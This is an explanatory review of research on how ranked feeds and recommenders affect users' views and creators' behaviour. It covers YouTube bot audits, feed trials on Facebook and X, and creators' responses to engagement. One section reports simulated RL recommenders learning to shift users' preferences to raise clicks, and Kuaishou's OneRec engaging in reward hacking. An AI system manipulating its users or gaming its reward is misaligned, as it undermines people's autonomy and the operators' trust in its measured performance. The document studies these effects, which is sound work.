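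They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of them heavy consumers of far-right videos, and gave each history to four bots. All four watched the user's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real user had watched. The other three followed simple rules: always take the top recommendation in the sidebar, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

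preference = average partisanship of the user's videos − average partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

If the user's videos average 0.20 and the bot's average 0.12, the researchers attribute the difference of 0.08 to the user's own choices. A negative difference would mean the recommender steered the bot to more partisan videos than the user chose.

The average gap between the bots was positive under all three rules. The baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar recommendation and 0.047 for the homepage, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 in the partisanship scores. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by another 0.002 to 0.003. For centrist users, the bots differed little. Results were similar for users who mostly watched far-left videos.

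This is compatible with the results of Haroon and colleagues, who compared later recommendations with earlier ones. A right-wing account can receive mostly right-wing recommendations that are still milder than what its owner would have picked.

The method can understate the recommender's influence. If every sidebar of 30 videos includes one far-right video, a viewer who always clicks on it will watch nothing but far-right material, while a bot that picks at random will rarely see any. The calculation attributes the whole difference to the viewer's preference, although the sidebar supplied every video. The real users had also been receiving recommendations for years, so the feedback loop may have partly shaped the tastes that the bots copied.

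In another test, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a moderate user's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos. The homepage became neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. The homepage adjusted more slowly for bots that had first watched 120 far-right videos. So YouTube responds when someone's interests change. But these bots were following a list of moderate videos, and a person who relies on the homepage to find videos might take longer to stop seeing far-right recommendations.

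Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to YouTube after 2019 because outsiders can't recreate the earlier system. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The viewing histories they used came from desktop browsers, as in the other studies of real viewers, so the results may not hold for people who swipe through short videos on a phone.

### Small groups and young users

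Studies of real users avoid the unnatural persistence of scripted accounts, but they include very few heavy viewers of extremist videos. In Chen and colleagues' data, 0.6% of participants, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The average results are informative about typical Americans, but seven people are too few to show how someone becomes a devoted viewer of extremist videos.

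*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) compares the YouTube viewing histories of 52 people whose views became more extreme between two surveys with those of 286 people whose views did not. Those who became more extreme watched more videos about gaming, science and technology, and vehicles, while the others watched more comedy, music and films. None of these categories is extreme in itself, and the gap may reflect differences in age or sex. The viewing histories also don't show which videos YouTube recommended, so the comparison can't separate the recommender's influence from the viewers' own interests.

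The same difficulty arises with young people and material about eating disorders or self-harm. Stray and colleagues cite studies in which bots programmed to watch unhealthy weight-loss videos tended to receive more of them. A bot that watches every such video to the end would exaggerate what an ordinary teenager sees. But it may be a fairly realistic imitation of a teenager with an eating disorder, who could find those videos hard to skip. An average across all teenagers would barely reflect that teenager's experience.

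To find out whether a platform protects minors, researchers would need at least two comparisons. To see whether the platform treats children differently, they could use an account registered to a 13-year-old and one registered to an adult to watch the same videos, including some about dieting, for the same length of time. To see how much of the dieting material depends on the child's own behaviour, they could use another 13-year-old's account to skip those videos. If that account still receives many dieting videos, the platform can't attribute them to that child's interests.

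## Does a ranked feed change what people think and feel?

Audits can't show whether a feed changes people's minds, so researchers have also run trials in which they alter some users' feeds, then survey those users and a control group. The results so far seem to conflict. Trials on Facebook and Instagram found no measurable effect on political attitudes, while trials on X found small effects.

### The 2020 election trials

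In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But political posts became about 15% more common, and untrustworthy content became about 69% more common.

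Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarization on issues or hostility towards the other party (affective polarization). One possible reason is that the chronological feed changed several things at once. If rude posts and misleading posts both make people dislike the other party, a feed with fewer of one and more of the other could leave their feelings unchanged.

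Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a narrower change. They first measured how much of what active adult users in the United States saw on Facebook came from like-minded sources. The median user got 50.4% from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than 75% from like-minded sources.

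The researchers then demoted all posts from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources with no clear leaning rose by more.

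None of the eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of them. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views.

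The treatment may have been weaker than it sounds, because politics made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed. The control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, so at that rate about 18 would be political. If about ten of those came from like-minded sources, cutting them by a third would remove about three political posts a day.

People in the treatment group were also more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw. Engagement-based ranking would normally show them more such posts as a result, so a platform would have to keep demoting them to stop the feedback loop from reversing the change.

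### Meta's emergency changes

During the chronological-feed trial, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's normal ranking, which was the control condition. The changes were meant to slow viral posts and limit inflammatory ones. The exact effects and timing of most of them are not public, according to a letter to *Science* quoted in Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

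Suppose the normal ranked feed usually shows people ten inflammatory posts a day and a chronological feed shows them six. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's number to six, a trial run at that time will find no difference, although there would be one in an ordinary month. *Science*, which had published the actual trial, ran an editorial warning that Meta's measures may have swayed the trial's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

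The trial is still a fair comparison with the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but it is much weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in general. The objection probably matters less for the trial by Nyhan and colleagues, because both of its groups kept the normal ranking apart from the demotion. Even in that trial, a calmer platform could have made like-minded posts less polarizing than usual.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

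The Facebook trials changed or removed the ranking for people who were used to a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested adding ranking for people who were used to a chronological feed. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

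The table shows how people who switched differed from people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The figures are in standard deviations, and positive political scores mean more conservative answers, except in the last row.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
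| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects of switching the algorithm on were all statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small. If answers followed a bell curve, a random person who switched the algorithm on would be more conservative than one who stayed on the chronological feed about 53% of the time. The gap was easier to see on single questions. About 41% of those who switched the algorithm on expressed a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

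These effects come from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, so they are less precise than they would be with the full sample. The comparison for switching the ranked feed off had about three times as many people, so a lack of data does not explain its smaller effects. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

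The posts the algorithm showed people are part of the explanation. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while the share from news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

The researchers also found that people who switched on the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. If these people had switched back to a chronological feed, conservative accounts would have supplied 60% more of the posts in it than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched off the algorithm kept following the same accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that this is why their opinions did not move back.

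The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. Among them, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not, a difference of about ten people. Opinions might also persist on their own, since someone who has come to distrust Zelensky may keep distrusting him whatever she reads next.

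### Why the trials on Facebook and X might differ

If the algorithm's influence lasts after someone switches it off, a trial that only switches it off will show no effect, even if the algorithm once changed people's minds. Suppose an algorithm recommends five activists to a woman, she follows them all, and her views shift. Years later, a researcher gives her a chronological feed, which still includes the five activists. Her views don't change, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the algorithm never affected them.

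The X trial supports this account because both comparisons used the same platform, weeks and questionnaire, and switching the ranked feed off had no effect, as on Facebook. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the trial. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference in results, but it could still come from something the researchers did not measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

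Other differences between the trials could explain the Facebook results without any lasting influence. Nearly half the posts in the X trial were political, compared with 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. The Facebook trials took place in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when many people had made up their minds, while the X trial asked about newer subjects in a year without a presidential election. X's algorithm also favoured one side. Nyhan and colleagues mostly measured whether people moved closer to their own side's positions, so if liberals and conservatives shifted in the same direction, their changes could largely cancel out in the averages.

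Even the direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which happened to be more conservative on X at the time. The same kind of ranking could favour the left on another platform or in another country.

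Neither the Facebook trials nor the X trial found an effect on affective polarization, so the results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to switch ranking both on and off on a second platform and ask the same questions. That would be difficult where almost everyone already has a ranked feed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The trials described so far changed the whole feed or demoted whole groups of sources. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the position of individual posts on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic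 practices and support for political violence. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes the trial, which lasted ten days and had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. Feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others', with a separate control group for each change. Hostile posts had made up about 11% of what participants saw. Pushing them down cut exposure to them by 91%, and adding more raised it by 23%.

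The day after the trial, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Most participants did not notice that the extension had changed their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

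Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison conveys the size of the effect but can make it sound lasting, and the researchers did not check whether it persisted beyond the next day. Both intervals also come close to zero.

A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut. This might mean that adding hostile posts does more harm than removing them does good, but the intervals are too wide to tell. Nyhan and colleagues raise the same possibility about like-minded sources.

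Short surveys inside the feed also asked about emotions. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.05 points less angry and 3.68 points less sad, while those who saw more were 5.13 points angrier and 4.38 points sadder. The differences were no longer significant in the survey after the trial, which asked about emotions over the past week. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that general surveys often miss the effects of ranking changes and that researchers should ask about specific experiences. These results are consistent with that argument, but also with anger that fades within hours.

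This result may differ from the Facebook result on affective polarization because of what each trial removed. Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook lowered the share of uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81%, or about one fewer uncivil post a day. Piccardi and colleagues removed almost all the hostile political posts from the feeds of people who saw a lot of politics. They recruited only desktop users whose feeds were at least 5% political, so the effect would probably be smaller for X users in general.

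### Choosing from slanted video recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments, one about gun control and three about the minimum wage. The researchers recruited 8,883 people to use a site built to look like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more from lists of four. The slanted version of the site recommended three videos that took the same side as the last one and one that took the other side, while the balanced version recommended two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

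The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Participants' opinions on the two policies hardly changed. The largest significant effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video about the minimum wage. Most other estimates were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04.

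But a difference of 12 points over four choices amounts to about half a video, so it would be surprising if opinions had changed much. The fourth experiment was a stronger test because participants had no choice of videos. Some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme, while others watched one that stayed at the same level. The escalating sequence had no detectable effect on their opinions. These results are good evidence against the idea that a single evening of increasingly extreme videos radicalizes the average viewer, at least on these two subjects. They can't rule out effects that build up over months or occur in a few susceptible people.

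### How much of the loop researchers have observed

Stray and colleagues describe a loop with three links. Audits with test accounts have often demonstrated the link from engagement to exposure, and the X trials now provide evidence from real users that exposure can change feelings and some opinions.

The idea that changes in what people think and feel then alter their engagement has the least support. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people liked or reposted, even though their feelings towards the other party had shifted. In the YouTube-like experiments, each choice affected the next list of recommendations through a fixed rule, so no recommender was learning from the participants.

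Gauthier and colleagues came closest to observing the whole loop. The algorithm changed what people saw, they followed different accounts, including activists, and those accounts changed their feeds again. Their opinions also changed over the same weeks. But the researchers measured opinions and followed accounts only at the end, so they can't tell whether following activists changed people's minds or people followed activists because their minds had already changed. They also did not test whether the new opinions altered what the algorithm recommended next.

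No trial described here has followed the same people through all three links. The trials also don't measure how ranking affects what creators post, a limitation Milli and colleagues note for the chronological-feed trial.

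## Could a recommender learn to change its users' preferences?

A recommender that predicts the next click can shift users' tastes by accident, as the models of feedback loops showed. It picks each item for its immediate appeal, without considering how the item might change those tastes. If engineers instead train the system to maximize engagement over weeks or months, it scores higher when its users become easier to engage, so changing their preferences can become part of its best strategy.

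The usual method for this kind of training is reinforcement learning (RL). A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually settles on the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that produces the highest total reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), from Google and YouTube, notes that most practical recommenders estimate only immediate engagement and proposes RL as a way to include long-term effects.

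### When building a taste pays

Suppose a woman clicks on 40% of the cooking videos the system shows her, no matter how many it shows. Her chance of clicking on a poker video starts at only 10%, but rises by ten percentage points with each one she is shown, until it reaches 60%. The table gives the expected number of clicks.

| Recommendations counted | Always cooking | Always poker |
|---|---|---|
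| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 16.5 |

A system that plans up to seven recommendations ahead gets the most clicks by showing her cooking videos, but one that plans eight or more ahead gets the most by turning her into a poker fan. To learn this, the system needs only enough data to find that early poker videos lead to more clicks later. It doesn't need a concept of taste.

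Many RL systems use a discount factor, γ, instead of a fixed horizon. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. If γ is 0.8, always recommending cooking is worth 2.0 discounted clicks and always recommending poker is worth 1.84. If γ is 0.9, cooking is worth 4.0 and poker 4.69. An engineer who raised γ for purely technical reasons could therefore change which taste the woman ends up with.

A longer horizon can also protect users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for immediate clicks will recommend clickbait, but a longer horizon can let it learn not to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But they also prove that, in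 a simple case where a user can change only once, permanently, and yields a higher average reward afterwards, influencing the user becomes the best policy over a long enough horizon.

### Incentives that short-term training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training a recommender only on immediate engagement can fail to stop it from learning to change its users' preferences. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, so it has an incentive to do either. The paper calls the second incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it didn't exist, and revealed if the training method allows the system to find it.

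They tested for this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by 0.5 points now but raises it by 1 point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its present reward should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, although each was still learning only from its present reward. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at selection time, so they spread.

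The safeguard also failed without selection among copies. Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it gave no weight to future rewards. A program that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a moment ago, which makes cooperation look more rewarding than it is.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. Showing a reader an article always increased the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Because more accurate recommenders might cause more change anyway, the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training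 still caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, but it caused less change below that level.

A countermeasure called context swapping moved each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from a program's actions went to another program. It largely worked in the game but not on the news site.

Platforms do something similar to population-based training when they run competing rankings for several weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. Each ranking may be trained on the next click, but the company selects for whatever raised engagement over those weeks, including any change in the users themselves. This selection is much weaker than in the experiment, because a company compares far fewer versions and random differences between them can hide a small effect.

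### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender directly on long-term reward. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes at least one choice that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received one point per click. The five types of user ranged from strong left to strong right. A strong left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side raises partisans' chance of clicking on their own side's posts, up to 75%.

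The recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, even though few clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and didn't use this strategy on centrists, whom the simulation made immune to polarization. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were not in its training.

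An example with invented numbers shows how the detour can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the strong left user's 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1. Seven opposing posts raise that chance to the 75% maximum. Showing them loses about 2.1 clicks, since each has a 10% chance of a click and a left-wing post would have had at least 40%. Over the next 15 posts, the higher rate brings in about 5.3 extra clicks.

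In the actual simulation, a crude alternative earned about as much reward as the tampering policy. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy even though a safer one was available at similar reward. Banning tampering would therefore have lost little engagement.

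The simulation assumed that opposing posts polarize users, based loosely on a field study of social media users, so it doesn't show that this happens to real people. It also used a version of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually, and the neural networks that large platforms use have no such guarantee.

### Estimating and penalizing the shift

If a platform could predict how a new policy would change its users' preferences, it could reject or adjust the policy before launch. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried making such predictions for simulated users. They trained a neural network on 7,500 histories of what users were offered and chose, and checked its predictions on another 2,500. The network inferred each user's changing preferences from those choices, and the researchers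 then used it to simulate how the same users would respond to a different recommender.

Preferences in this world were directions on a circle, and all users started near 130°. In two regions, around 80° and 270°, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt tastes that suited what they expected to be offered. An RL recommender pushed nearly everyone into one region. A myopic recommender, which maximized only immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser extent.

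To penalize such shifts, the researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and those they would have developed under a recommender that picked at random. The penalized system trained on all three scores, weighted equally. The table gives average totals from runs in which the systems trained on the simulated users themselves.

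| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic | RL | Penalized RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Ordinary RL scored highest of the three on the usual measure of engagement (first row), but the choices it led users to make scored slightly below zero when judged by their original tastes. The penalized system's high scores in the other two rows are less impressive because it was trained on those measures. Its engagement was only 8% below the myopic system's but 30% below ordinary RL's, which is a lot for a company to accept.

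The method worked nearly as well when the penalized system trained on the neural network's imitation of the users. But the network overestimated ordinary RL's total across the three scores as 8.91, when the true total was 6.33. It still ranked the policies correctly, but a platform that used such estimates to set a safety limit might approve a policy that breaks it. The researchers also say they designed the environment so that RL's incentive to change preferences would affect its behavior, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

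### Which changes are legitimate?

Any penalty for changing preferences needs a baseline, because people's preferences change anyway. If the invented example used Spanish lessons instead of poker, the arithmetic would stay the same, but many people would praise the system for gradually building an interest. Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same point formally, showing that two situations can be mathematically identical and still differ in whether the influence seems acceptable.

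The paper's main example is Bob, who at first rates a conspiracy video at −100. Watching one makes him a believer, and he rates the next at +100. If each video counts according to his view at the time, converting him gives a positive total from the third video on. Before the change, he would want the system never to show him such videos, but afterwards he would want it always to show them. The paper compares eight answers to which view should count and finds a fault in each.

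| Preferences that count | Attraction | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | That is the person living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the user has at the end | Judgement often improves with time | Rewards any change the user comes to endorse |
| Those the user had at the start | Seems to remove the reason to change anyone | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
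| Those the user would have had without the system | Allows natural change | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| Current ones, with a ban on altering their natural course | Blocks influence directly | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Current ones, for the next step only | The system ignores the future | Still favours clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Gives a clear standard | Somebody has to choose it |
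| Every set the user could come to have | Acts only if all of them prefer the result to having no system | Often permits only inaction |

Serving a person's initial preferences can even give a system a reason to change that person. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

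The natural course of someone's preferences is also hard to observe. The 2022 simulation used random recommendations as a stand-in, but a random feed also influences users. The simulated users who received it drifted towards the region opposite the one that RL favoured. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who skip some recommendations to return to their "innate" preferences. This assumes that people have a fixed taste to return to, which is doubtful for someone who grew up with the feed.

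### How much of this happens on real platforms?

The evidence that recommenders learn to change people comes entirely from simulations. Studies of real people, including those that measured small shifts in attitude on X, offer some evidence that recommendations can change them, but not that a system has discovered such an effect and used it. In a laboratory study, *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), recommendations altered how much participants liked songs, particularly when they trusted the system. Trust depended on how accurate the system had been, so a recommender could gain influence by making good predictions.

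Learning to change users' preferences would be difficult for a recommender. Suppose an early recommendation raises a later click rate from 40% to 41%. A controlled trial would need about 38,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. A large platform has enough users, but its recommender must also separate the effect of one item from the effects of thousands of others and of everything else in people's lives. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) lists extremely sparse feedback among the reasons RL recommenders are hard to deploy, along with uncertainty about what to reward and the difficulty of testing a policy on old data.

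RL methods are in wider use than De Pasquale and colleagues suggest when they call them largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. YouTube tested an RL component in its live recommender years ago, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that it changed watch time by less than 1%. At the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, the RL-trained recommender OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for Kuaishou's online shopping that serves more than 400 million people a day.

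These systems use RL, but the published designs don't reward planning. During training, OneRec generates 512 candidate videos for a user, and a second model scores each one by its predicted engagement. Training then makes OneRec more likely to generate the candidates with above-average scores. A video's score doesn't increase for making the user more receptive to later videos. Matveev and colleagues say that OneRec learns to agree with its scoring model "rather than optimize long-term reward".

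OneRec learned to exploit its score. When Kuaishou's engineers trained it on its own latest suggestions instead of those of an older model, the predicted rate of viewing rose by 5.6%, but the time people spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. The report attributes this to "slight reward hacking", meaning the system raised its score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. In another test, the engineers reduced the reward for videos from viral content farms once these exceeded a set share. Exposure to them fell by 9.6%, and watch time held steady. So a penalty can work in a live recommender when the platform can count what it wants less of, but nobody can count changes in preference that way.

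Other work comes closer to planning. Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender to maximize likes and listening over a whole session, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. A song ten steps ahead counts for 35% as much as the next one, and a song fifty steps ahead for 0.5%, so the system could earn more reward by building a taste within an evening, but hardly any by building one over months. They evaluated it only on recorded data. Carroll and colleagues (2024) also cite work by Cai and colleagues (2023) on using RL to increase retention in a very large short-video recommender. Retention depends on whether people come back, so rewarding it extends the horizon beyond a single session.

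Kuaishou also used a longer horizon to choose which system to launch than to train OneRec. It tried OneRec on 5% of traffic for a week and judged it by time spent in the app and a seven-day measure of user activity. A version that raised those figures by changing what people liked would have counted as an improvement.

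## How do creators adapt to what the ranking rewards?

Like recommenders, creators learn from feedback, because they watch which of their posts do well. Researchers can find out which styles are rewarded by comparing the engagement of different kinds of post. But they have to follow the same people over time, or alter the rewards in an experiment, to find out whether anyone changed style because of the reward.

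### Which styles earn engagement

Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026), in *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, used a language model to classify 2.2 million public statements by members of the 118th US Congress (2023–2025). They separated personal attacks, such as insults to someone's intelligence or integrity, from criticism of policy. On X, posts with personal attacks averaged 606 reposts and 2,369 likes, compared with 244 and 760 for posts that criticized policy.

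These averages pool politicians with very different audiences. Suppose a famous senator gets 2,000 likes for anything she posts and an obscure one gets 100. If the famous senator writes most of the attacks, attacks will have a high average even if neither senator gains any likes by attacking. Most members also don't respond to the reward, since about two thirds of them used personal attacks in less than 1% of their statements. Members who frequently attacked others got much more cable news coverage, but no measurable advantage in votes or fundraising. If they were seeking attention, they could get it from cable news as well as from X's ranking.

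Politicians who rely on likes to judge public opinion can also misread what the public wants. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that those dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than those engaging with them constructively. But in a survey of the broader public, people if anything preferred the constructive tweets.

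Uncivil posts generally reduced legislators' visibility on Facebook and Twitter, according to a study described in PsyPost's *Sharing false information online boosts visibility for Republican legislators, study finds*. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that mild hostility may increase engagement while open abuse does not. On X, engagement rose with a post's toxicity score up to about 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then fell. On Bluesky, a smaller rival, it peaked at about 0.31. The most successful 1% of posts on X had a median toxicity of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for all the posts in the study.

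### Do people change how they post?

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong combined with blame or a wish to punish. They used it to follow 7,331 users over time through 12.7 million tweets. When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they estimated that the user would express 2–3% more outrage the next day. The estimate controlled for how much the user tweeted, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets.

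For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that means one extra tweet every three to five days. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Likes may not account for all of the increase. A continuing scandal could make someone angry for two days and also lead their followers to give more likes on the first day. Brady and colleagues checked for events that affected everyone on a given day, but a scandal in one user's home town could still produce the same pattern.

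Researchers ran two experiments with a total of 240 people on an imitation of Twitter. Each participant chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice earned. When outraged tweets earned more likes on average, participants chose them increasingly often. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead. The experiments show that likes can lead people to post more outrage or less. They don't show how strongly likes motivate people in ordinary life, because the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect them.

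Participants in the experiments also learned from other people's tweets, without any reward. Before making their first choice, they scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Those who saw mostly outrage favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one on that choice, before they had received any likes. A ranking that fills people's feeds with outrage could therefore lead them to imitate it even if their own posts get no attention.

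Rewards may affect how often people post as well as what they write. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* reports an experiment in which changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting.

Politicians can adapt to what earns engagement without becoming more hostile. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *From Attention to Dialogue*, studied how US state legislators on Twitter replied to and mentioned people on the other side in 2020 and 2021. They compared each post's engagement with that of the same legislator's recent posts, so that they would not mistake an author's fame for the success of a style. In the weeks after a cross-party post did unusually well, Republicans mentioned people on the other side 2.2% more and Democrats 1.3% more. Their later posts also contained slightly more causal reasoning and, in mentions, more positive emotion. Most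 changes were around 1%.

These results are associations, and "causal reasoning" is a generous label, since it could include a post saying that prices rose because of the other party. Incivility was also associated with 18% higher engagement for Republicans' cross-party replies, so politeness did not always earn more engagement. In mentions, incivility was associated with lower engagement for both parties.

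Long-term trends are harder to interpret. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025) analysed millions of messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2022 and found that the messages became more partisan and negative as social media use grew. Partisan and negative messages also got more positive engagement, which the paper suggests as one possible reason for the shift. But Congress's membership changed over those years, so some of the trend may come from new members who were already more partisan.

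Findings also depend on what a study measures. *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of angry rhetoric, while Jacob and colleagues found that Republicans made more personal attacks. Both findings can be true, because a politician can be angry about a policy without insulting anyone.

### What creators believe the algorithm rewards

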